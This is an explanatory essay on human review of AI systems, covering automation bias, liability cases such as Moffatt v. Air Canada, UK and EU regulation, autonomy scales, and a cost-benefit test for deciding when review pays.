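A more accurate system can still produce better results overall, even when reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a bank's tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. If a new version is wrong in only ten cases and she catches three, seven get through. Applicants are much better off, but nearly all of their protection now comes from the tool's accuracy, so the bank would be wrong to describe the reviewer as its main safeguard.

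### Does human review excuse a flawed system?

Ben Green made a broader objection to oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them, but people do not reliably catch the errors, so the condition does little to reduce harm. It also makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. On this view, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

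Some failures strongly support Green's case because no individual reviewer could have seen them. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't work out either figure. Another US algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated them as less in need. A nurse could have reviewed every recommendation carefully without finding this bias, since each one matched the patient's records.

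The reply to Green is that review can work if it is designed for a particular task and tested. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support, so there was no sign of a dangerous rise in missed cases. The trial has not yet shown whether AI support reduces deaths.

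MASAI tested the software, the radiologists and the division of work between them together. It found that the combined result was better, without showing that radiologists catch most of the AI's mistakes. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the task is narrow and a person can check the output easily, for example by looking at the marked spot. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Checking most recommendations about loans, benefits or job applicants seems more like checking a diagnosis than looking at a marked spot.

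Green's proposal is closer to this reply than the dispute suggests. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. The disagreement is over what should happen when that evidence is missing, as it usually is. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer could meet its oversight duties without ever measuring how many errors its reviewers catch, and Green's criticism applies fully to reviewers who have not been tested.

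### What improves review?

There is only weak evidence for the common suggestion that reviewers can avoid deferring to the machine by recording their own judgement before they see its recommendation. In the 2026 diagnosis trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimates across a key threshold, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 correct judgements. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Judging first does leave a record of what the reviewer thought independently, but it takes up most of the time the tool was supposed to save, so a bank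 might reserve it for a sample of cases.

Telling reviewers how confident the system is has had mixed results. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference. A 2026 trial with a newer model had more success using ratings from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured light that combined ratings from three unrelated models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both cues together, so either might account for the gain. It also used errors that the researchers had inserted. Other models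 may spot these more easily than errors they are prone to make themselves, and the light will be green if all three share the mistake.

Flagging only serious problems reduces the number of alerts a reviewer has to read. An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. The automatic version checked every visit, but Penda had to raise the threshold for red alerts because clinicians begin to ignore warnings that appear too often. During the 2025 study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Their care may have improved, or they may have learned what to write to avoid the alert. Selective flagging can also lead to errors of omission, because a clinician who sees a green signal may not look further. Deployers that use it should therefore also check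 some of the cases the system did not flag.

Training to use AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, although the trial had no untrained group and so could not show whether the course had helped a little. Skill in the underlying task may matter more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as normal without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated the same share as normal with and without AI. Experience helped less in the mammogram experiment, where even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. If task skill is the better protection, a bank that stops training officers to assess loans themselves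 because the tool does it will lose reviewers who can challenge the tool.

Airports test luggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A bank could test its officers in the same way by planting flawed recommendations, if it withdraws them before they affect an applicant. If an officer catches 40 of 50, her true detection rate for that kind of error is probably between 67% and 89%. The trials in Pakistan and elsewhere used planted errors to measure doctors' performance, not to improve it, so there is better evidence that the method works as a test than that it makes reviewers better at catching errors. Frequent planting might also distort the result, because reviewers who expect more errors may become more suspicious of everything. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about radiologists whose reading lists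 contain an unusually high share of cancers.

The kinds of errors a bank plants matter as much as the number, and they should match the mistakes its current system makes. An officer who catches every invented document may still fail to notice that a genuine clause comes from an out-of-date contract, and the results from Chanda and colleagues suggest that she is far more likely to miss the second kind of error.

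## Who answers for harmful advice or action?

Some bad recommendations get past every reviewer. When one harms a person's finances or health, the software cannot compensate them, so that person bears the loss unless the law makes a company or a professional pay. Courts have decided few such cases, and the best known concerns an airline ticket.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare retroactively. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* reports that the chatbot gave a time limit of 90 days after the flight. Moffatt booked, then learned from employees that Air Canada did not accept retroactive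 applications. Another page of the same website had the correct policy.

Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that certain terms in its tariff protected it.

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) sets out the five things Moffatt had to prove. First, Air Canada had to owe a duty of care, which it did because Moffatt was its customer. Second, its statement had to be untrue or misleading, and it was. Third, the airline had to have been careless, and the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Fourth, Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on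 the statement. The airline argued that the right answer was elsewhere on its site, but it could not explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another. Fifth, the reliance had to cause a loss, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada did not explain why it should not be liable for its chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". According to Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him*, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

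The ruling has little force as precedent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and its members need not follow one another's decisions. In a different airline case, one member called an earlier decision "not binding on me". Air Canada, represented by an employee, offered no information about how its chatbot worked. Sookman thinks the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the system, and he later added that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI at all. The chatbot had also misstated a written policy, and that kind of error is much easier to prove than a bad recommendation.

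### What a claimant has to prove

In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. AI makes the second and third elements harder to prove. A wrong answer does not prove carelessness, because even a carefully tested system makes mistakes, and the company holds the test results that would show whether it was careless. To prove causation, the claimant needs to know what answer the system gave her. It may give a different one when she asks again, so she depends on logs that the company may not have kept.

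Negligence claims for purely financial loss face a further obstacle in England. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963, courts have usually allowed such claims over bad advice only if the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant for that advice. A bank that advises its own customer may well have done so, but the company that supplied the bank's language model is less likely to have, because it probably does not know of the customer.

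Professional malpractice is negligence judged by the standards of the defendant's profession. An English court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and whether their view is logical. The claimant usually needs expert witnesses from the same profession. There is no settled practice yet for using many AI tools, so the experts may disagree about whether a competent doctor would have used the tool, let alone followed its advice. The claim also applies only to professionals, so a patient can sue the doctor who relied on a chatbot but cannot bring the same claim against the chatbot, which belongs to no profession whose standards a court could apply.

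Under product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. In the United States, claimants have had difficulty establishing that software that supplies information is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenager, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so the distinction was not tested at trial. Even if a court accepts that an advisory system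 is a product, one wrong answer in a thousand may not make it defective, and the claimant may have to show that a safer design was available.

Under UK consumer law, a trader must provide services with reasonable care and skill and must not mislead consumers about prices, products or their rights. Because these rules concern how the trader treated the customer, she has less need to find out which component failed or who wrote it. She still needs a record of what the system told her to show a court, because a personalised answer, unlike an advertisement, is not public. These rules generally do not protect a company that buys advice for its business.

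### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, tries to solve some of these problems of proof. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by later updates under their control.

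If an app gives a diabetic patient too high an insulin dose and she ends up in hospital, she must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction injured her.

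The manufacturer might comply by handing over thousands of pages that her experts cannot interpret. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, for example with evidence that she entered the wrong weight.

The directive provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help a borrower who refinanced at a loss or a job applicant rejected by a biased tool. Under its recitals, information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's wrong answer is only information, like the mushroom encyclopedia,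 or evidence of a defect in the software that generated it. The second reading seems better for an insulin app, because the app is sold to calculate correct doses.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal from the European Commission in 2022, would have helped with some of the excluded claims. It covered fault-based claims under national law and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants with financial losses must now rely on fault rules that differ across the 27 member states.

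### Can the software company be liable?

Moffatt sued the company that used the chatbot. Several American claimants have instead sued the company that made the system, and these cases consist mostly of allegations so far.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday replied that it was neither his employer nor an employment agency.

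In July 2024, a federal judge in California rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the discrimination case against it continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The judge reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional job of screening candidates, and that exempting software vendors would let employers avoid discrimination law by delegating decisions to them. A spreadsheet supplier would not be an agent on this reasoning, because a spreadsheet only applies the employer's own criteria. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone, but they established that a vendor can be sued. This matters because one vendor's tool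 may screen applicants for thousands of employers.

The suits over professional advice are at an earlier stage. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a claim that the insurer Nippon Life brought in a federal court in Illinois. Nippon Life alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and that her lawyer told her a year later that she could not reopen it. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT's answer was yes, and she dismissed her lawyers and brought two lawsuits with more than 60 filings, all written by ChatGPT. One of the citations was allegedly invented.

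Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew about the chats through its monitoring. OpenAI may be right about ChatGPT, but that would not settle the case, since a company can be at fault for a tool that has no intentions. Nippon still has to show what OpenAI itself knew and intended about this one settlement, which looks difficult given ChatGPT's vast number of users.

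The licensing claim also has a weakness, because Nippon relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals instead of the 1917 Illinois statute that bans corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss it. It is an unusual test of liability for advice because the claimant is the opponent of the person who received the advice.

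Two other suits are closer to ordinary malpractice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. Neither report describes any finding against OpenAI. If the cases reach trial, causation will probably be a central dispute, including what exactly the user asked, what warnings appeared, and what the user would have done without the answer.

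### What UK regulators expect

British regulators have concentrated on the business that uses or supplies an agent. The FCA, the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In March 2026 they published a discussion paper on agents. According to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*, the discussion paper emphasises that an organisation is just as responsible for complying with the law however autonomous its AI becomes. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises this as meaning that an organisation cannot use "my agent did it" as a defence.

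The March paper also describes a "many hands problem". One company may supply the model, a second may build a product around it and a third may offer that product to customers. In the paper's division of roles, model providers help with monitoring and emergency controls, system providers adapt those controls to the setting, and deployers oversee the system in use. This helps to assign tasks in advance, but after an accident each company may still blame the next. The law firm Wiggin quotes the regulators as acknowledging that autonomy and cascading errors may make responsibility harder to establish.

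On 30 October the four DRCF regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of firms bringing such agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He also notes that the government has not published a position on agents that use public services for citizens, where a mistake could cause someone to lose a benefit.

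The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives the most specific statement of a deployer's duties. A business answers for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, test the agent before launch, have an experienced person review its exchanges with customers, and correct problems quickly. For example, if a refund agent overlooks the shop's extended returns policy, the shop should change the agent's instructions or workflow. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Since April 2025 it has been able to impose fines and order redress without first going to court, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

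The first large test of these principles began on 24 November 2026, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. The CMA (2026) said that day that suppliers must understand the risks and act on them, because they will always know far more about the product than their customers do. Their terms must match their marketing and must not surprise consumers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after discussions with the CMA, which did not say what had changed. The CMA is still in talks with Meta and has not found that Muse breaks the law. It also urged users to check the agent's permissions regularly. That advice is sensible, but it would be a poor basis for blaming a user whose agent exceeded settings she did not understand.

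### Industry's case against new rules

UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) argues for regulatory restraint on behalf of some 300 banking and finance firms. It says existing laws already cover agents because they are not tied to a particular technology. It also warns that rules, or even guidance, issued before regulators understand agents could prevent useful products without protecting anyone. UK Finance would prefer regulators to work through particular cases with firms. The CMA has some sympathy with this view. According to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, it does not currently favour sweeping rules that might be "heavy-handed".

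Yet UK Finance also calls liability "a key area of uncertainty". Its members are unsure who bears the loss when a customer's agent makes a bad purchase, or whether using an agent affects the "gross negligence" test when a customer seeks reimbursement after a payment scam. Banks must validate software from outside suppliers as strictly as their own, but suppliers may refuse to give them the necessary documents. UK Finance therefore wants technology companies to carry some of the responsibility, and suggests that regulators set expectations for what suppliers must disclose.

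Banks have an obvious interest in moving costs to their suppliers, but their complaint about documents is sound. A deployer cannot supervise a system whose test results it has never seen. Requiring providers to share those results would fill a gap without requiring a new theory of liability. The case for waiting is weaker where consumers are concerned. Digital Watch observes that the UK relies more on enforcement after harm than the EU does. It also reports that in the DRCF's most acute near-term scenario, agents of limited ability are in use everywhere. If that happens, many customers will lose money before the first enforcement case ends.

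UK Finance argues that requiring human involvement may conflict with the purpose of an agent, and proposes supervision based on risk, with a focus on outcomes. Under the CMA's guidance, a person should actively check that the agent is making correct decisions. But reviewers often miss errors, so hiring such a person doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Measuring outcomes would give better evidence, provided that the business also pays for bad outcomes.

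### The clinician's double exposure

A doctor may harm a patient by following wrong advice from an AI system or by rejecting right advice. Either mistake may lead to a lawsuit, and if the doctor rejected right advice, the hospital's records will show that the system gave it. Malpractice law compares the doctor with other doctors, so its effect depends partly on what jurors think a competent doctor would do with such advice.

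Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in 2021 with 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. The researchers concluded that liability would probably not deter doctors from using AI, contrary to what many legal scholars had feared.

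In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had detected it and the radiologist disagreed. The corresponding figures for lung cancer were about 65%, 64% and 79%. The radiologist thus gained little protection when the AI made the same mistake, and was judged considerably more harshly when the AI had been right. In some comparisons, participants blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

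These participants read short stories online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. They do suggest that radiologists have an incentive to defer to the AI when in doubt, because every rejected warning could become evidence. Such deference would increase errors of commission and unnecessary treatment. Bernstein's result on error rates suggests a partial remedy. If half of a tool's warnings are false alarms, a court should hear that before it decides whether ignoring one was careless. A short note explaining why the doctor disagreed would also help in court and when the hospital reviews the tool.

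### Can responsibility disappear?

Compensation and blame are separate matters, and some philosophers think that learning machines leave nobody to blame. In a 2004 article, Andreas Matthias started from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The manufacturer or the operator can do this with an ordinary machine. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour after leaving the factory, in ways that neither can predict. Matthias concluded that no one has enough control to be responsible for what such a machine does, and called this a "responsibility gap". In his view, society would have to give up these machines or find another way to deal with the gap.

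One reply is that a company controls whether to release a system it cannot predict, just as the owner of a dangerous dog cannot foresee each bite but can keep the dog on a lead. The opposing argument also fits many current products less closely than it may seem, because most language models' weights do not change while customers use them. The provider decides when to update the models and can test each version first. Their output remains hard to predict, but the provider knows this when it puts them on sale.

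Legal responsibility to pay has never required complete control. Employers pay for the negligence of employees who seemed careful, and manufacturers pay for defects that ordinary care would not have revealed. Compensation meets the victim's need for money but not the desire to see someone deservedly punished. John Danaher called this unmet desire a "retribution gap" in 2016. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers several problems with different solutions, including a lack of anyone to blame, a lack of anyone who can explain what happened, and engineers who do not see prevention as their job. A payout from Air Canada would solve none of these three problems, though better records and clearer duties might help with the last two.

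The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that blame could instead land on someone too easily. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers.

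A crash in Tempe, Arizona, both supports this idea and shows its limits. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she was partly at fault. Elish's concept is most useful for asking how much blame each party deserves. Uber had designed Vasquez's one task so that she had to watch for hours for something that almost never happened.

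People may be inclined to judge this way. In experiments that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020, participants read about crashes in which a human driver and an automated car had both made mistakes, and they blamed the human more. The recruitment officer with a minute for each application is in a similar position to the safety driver. Her employer will usually have to pay for her negligence, so a lawsuit is unlikely to ruin her, but she may still lose her job for missing an error.

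### Who pays for the refinancing?

In the mortgage example, suppose the borrower follows the app's advice, the agent completes the switch, and she sells the house after eighteen months. She has lost £2,000. If the app asked about her plans, told her that switching would pay off only after two and a half years, and relied on her honest answer that she meant to stay, she probably has to bear the loss herself, because the advice was reasonable when she received it.

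The result should be different if the app never asked whether she planned to move, or if it ignored signs of a new job in another town. The bank would then have recommended a loan without a proper basis, and it would struggle to defend itself by pointing out that she pressed "approve" after being promised £6,000 in savings. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and decides what is fair in the circumstances, so she does not have to prove each element of negligence. If she deliberately hid her plans to move, her claim will be reduced or fail.

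Suppose instead that the app gets a fact wrong. It reads an old contract and tells her that the early repayment charge is 1%, or £2,000, when it is £4,000. She would have kept her old loan had she known, and she sells after only a year. She has paid £5,000 to save £2,000, a loss of £3,000. Had the app's figure been correct, she would still have lost £1,000. English courts have traditionally held someone who only supplies information liable for the consequences of the information being wrong, here £2,000. Someone who advises on whether to enter the transaction may owe the full £3,000. In 2021 the Supreme Court moved away from these labels and asked what risk the defendant's duty was meant to guard against, but the answer may well be the same. Moving from retrieval to advice can therefore increase the damages as well as the regulatory burden. If she would have switched even knowing the true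 charge, the error caused her no loss.

The provider may also be at fault. Suppose an update makes the agent repay old loans before customers have confirmed, and 3,000 customers lose an average of £2,000. They will claim against the bank, because they have a contract with it and little prospect of recovering a purely financial loss from a provider they never dealt with. The bank can then claim from the provider under its supply contract, but if that contract caps the provider's liability at £500,000, the bank bears £5.5 million of the £6 million loss. The bank cannot use the supply contract to escape its duties to customers and regulators, as SCL's *When AI Acts* points out, so it has to negotiate the cap before it launches the product.

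If the borrower uses a start-up's personal agent instead, the bank answers for its own figures and its lending decision but generally not for the start-up's advice. The CMA has considered a similar agent that switches providers for a consumer. According to the law firm Ashurst, the CMA's suggested safeguards include accepting liability for the agent's actions and requiring the consumer's confirmation. A start-up that arranges borrowing may also need FCA authorisation. Without it, the borrower may have no ombudsman to complain to, and would recover little by winning in court if the start-up had run out of money.

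In each version, the outcome depends on what the app showed her, what she had told it, and which model and contract it used. The bank or the start-up holds nearly all of that evidence. It should keep the full exchange, the source documents and the version of the system for at least as long as she can bring a claim, and give her a copy when she complains.

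## Which decisions should need a human?

A business that pays for its system's mistakes has a reason to choose carefully which outputs a person checks before they take effect. The law requires human involvement in some decisions but rarely specifies how much checking is worthwhile. Reviewers who check everything spend much of their time on cases that did not need them, but if an organisation reviews too little, the errors it misses harm customers.

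### Scales for dividing the work

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea machines, listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

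The change between levels 5 and 6 is easy to overlook. If a loan officer is ill and nobody opens her queue, no loans go out at level 5, but every loan in the queue goes out at level 6. She can stop a loan at either level, so a policy that guarantees only "the ability to intervene" does not distinguish between them.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that four stages of a task can each be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single score can hide large differences between these stages. In the table below, which uses invented scores, the loan system collects applicants' documents, works out what they can afford and suggests an answer, but an officer makes the decision and carries it out. The card system waits for a clerk to enter a report of theft, then chooses which of the customer's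 cards to block and blocks them.

| Stage | Loan system | Card system |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 9 | 2 |
| Analysing it | 8 | 2 |
| Choosing an action | 4 | 9 |
| Carrying it out | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The two systems need different safeguards despite their equal averages. The loan system cannot refuse anyone by itself, so the main danger is that it misreads a document or leaves something out of the file. The card system can leave a customer abroad without money before any employee notices, so the bank needs a fast way to reverse a block.

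A low level of automation for actions can also give false comfort. Suppose a fraud system reads 10,000 accounts and flags 50, and an officer decides whether to freeze each one. A person approves every freeze, but the system alone has determined that nobody will look at the other 9,950 accounts. If 20 of those are fraudulent, having a second officer sign off on each freeze will not catch them. To find any of them, the bank would have to check some of the unflagged accounts.

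Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the user's role:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
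- An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise change what it does.

The same model can work at any of these levels of autonomy, because a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before each step. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision rather than a consequence of capability. They warn that approvers may lose interest and approve everything, and that an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential enough to need permission. Their framework is a proposal, which they illustrate with an imagined research assistant.

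*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, the decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, how independently it makes them in practice. An agent with authority to spend £500 has little autonomy if it asks before every purchase. The paper also introduces a continuous autonomy score and tests it in a simulated "beer game", in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. The score was only weakly linked to costs. Companies further from the final customer did better with more autonomy, while those closer did worse. A simulated game cannot establish the right level of autonomy for a real supply chain, but the result gives reason to doubt that one level suits every part of an organisation.

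### When does review pay for itself?

These scales describe who does what, but not whether a person's involvement improves the result. A simple test is to compare the expected loss with and without review. If the system's error rate is p and the average loss from an uncaught error is L, the expected loss per case without review is p × L.

With review, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, so the loss from the remaining errors is p × (1 − c) × L. Review also costs k per case. The reviewer will sometimes overturn a correct output, and if this happens to a share f of them at an average loss of M, it adds (1 − p) × f × M. Review lowers the total when

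p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × M.

Suppose a bank's officers review refinancing recommendations before customers see them. The system is wrong in 4% of cases, and a wrong recommendation costs the customer £2,000 on average. Each review costs £10. Officers wrongly overturn 2% of the correct recommendations, which costs the customer £300 in lost savings. If they catch half the errors, the benefit per case is 0.04 × 0.5 × £2,000 = £40. The cost per case is £10 + 0.96 × 0.02 × £300 = £15.76, so review is worthwhile. If they catch only a tenth of the errors, the benefit falls to £8, which is less than the cost.

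Per 1,000 cases, the better officers prevent 20 of the 40 errors but introduce about 19 new ones, so the total falls only to about 39. Review is still worthwhile because it replaces errors that cost £2,000 with errors that cost £300. A bank that measured only accuracy would see almost no benefit from review.

The officers need to catch about 20% of the errors to break even. That is close to the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but a bank would have to measure its own officers. Making the officers more suspicious may not help. If it raises the share of errors they catch to 80% but also makes them overturn 15% of correct recommendations, the benefit is £64 and the cost is £53.20, so the net gain falls from £24.24 to £10.80 per case.

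As the system improves, fewer decisions justify human review, and they are the ones where errors cost the most. If officers catch half of the errors, review costs more than it saves once the error rate drops below about 1.6%. At an error rate of 0.5%, review would save money only if the average error cost more than about £6,400.

A bank can often do better by applying the test to groups of cases. Suppose the 4% average error rate combines a 16% rate among the fifth of customers with irregular incomes and a 1% rate among the rest. Reviewing everyone gains £24,240 per 1,000 cases. Reviewing only the customers with irregular incomes gains about £29,000, because reviewing the others costs more than it saves. The bank should choose these groups using measured error rates rather than the system's own confidence, which may be poorly calibrated.

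The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The bank knows the error rate and the share of errors its officers catch, and the second does not fall as the first improves.
- A caught error causes no loss. If officers notice a problem but replace the recommendation with another bad one, the benefit is smaller.
- Officers are as likely to catch expensive errors as cheap ones. If they mostly find small mistakes, the formula overstates the value of review.
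- The cost of review includes any harm from delay.
- The losses include those of everyone affected. If the bank counts only £200 that it expects to pay in compensation per error, the benefit appears to be £4, less than the officer's time.

Banks have an incentive to violate the last assumption, so whoever approves the calculation should check whose losses it includes before checking the arithmetic.

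### Irreversible and repeated errors

A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £2 million has the same average loss as a certain loss of £2,000, but a small company could survive losing £2,000 and not £2 million. The problem is worse when money cannot repair the harm, as when a landlord wrongly evicts a family or a hospital removes a healthy organ. Setting L very high may give the right answer, but it presents a moral judgement as an estimate. An organisation can instead list the irreversible actions that always need approval and use the test for everything else.

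Whether an action can be undone also affects when a person should review it. If a bank can undo a wrong account change the next day at little cost, L is small and correcting the mistake afterward may be enough. When nobody can undo the action, only review beforehand protects the person affected. Making actions inexpensive to reverse can therefore remove the need for many approvals.

The test also gives the same result whether errors come singly or together. If errors occur independently at a rate of 4%, a bank with 1,000 cases can expect about 40 errors and will rarely see more than 55. If instead there is a 4% chance that a flaw in a software update will make every recommendation wrong, the average is still 40 errors, but the bank will usually have none and occasionally have 1,000, at a cost of £2 million.

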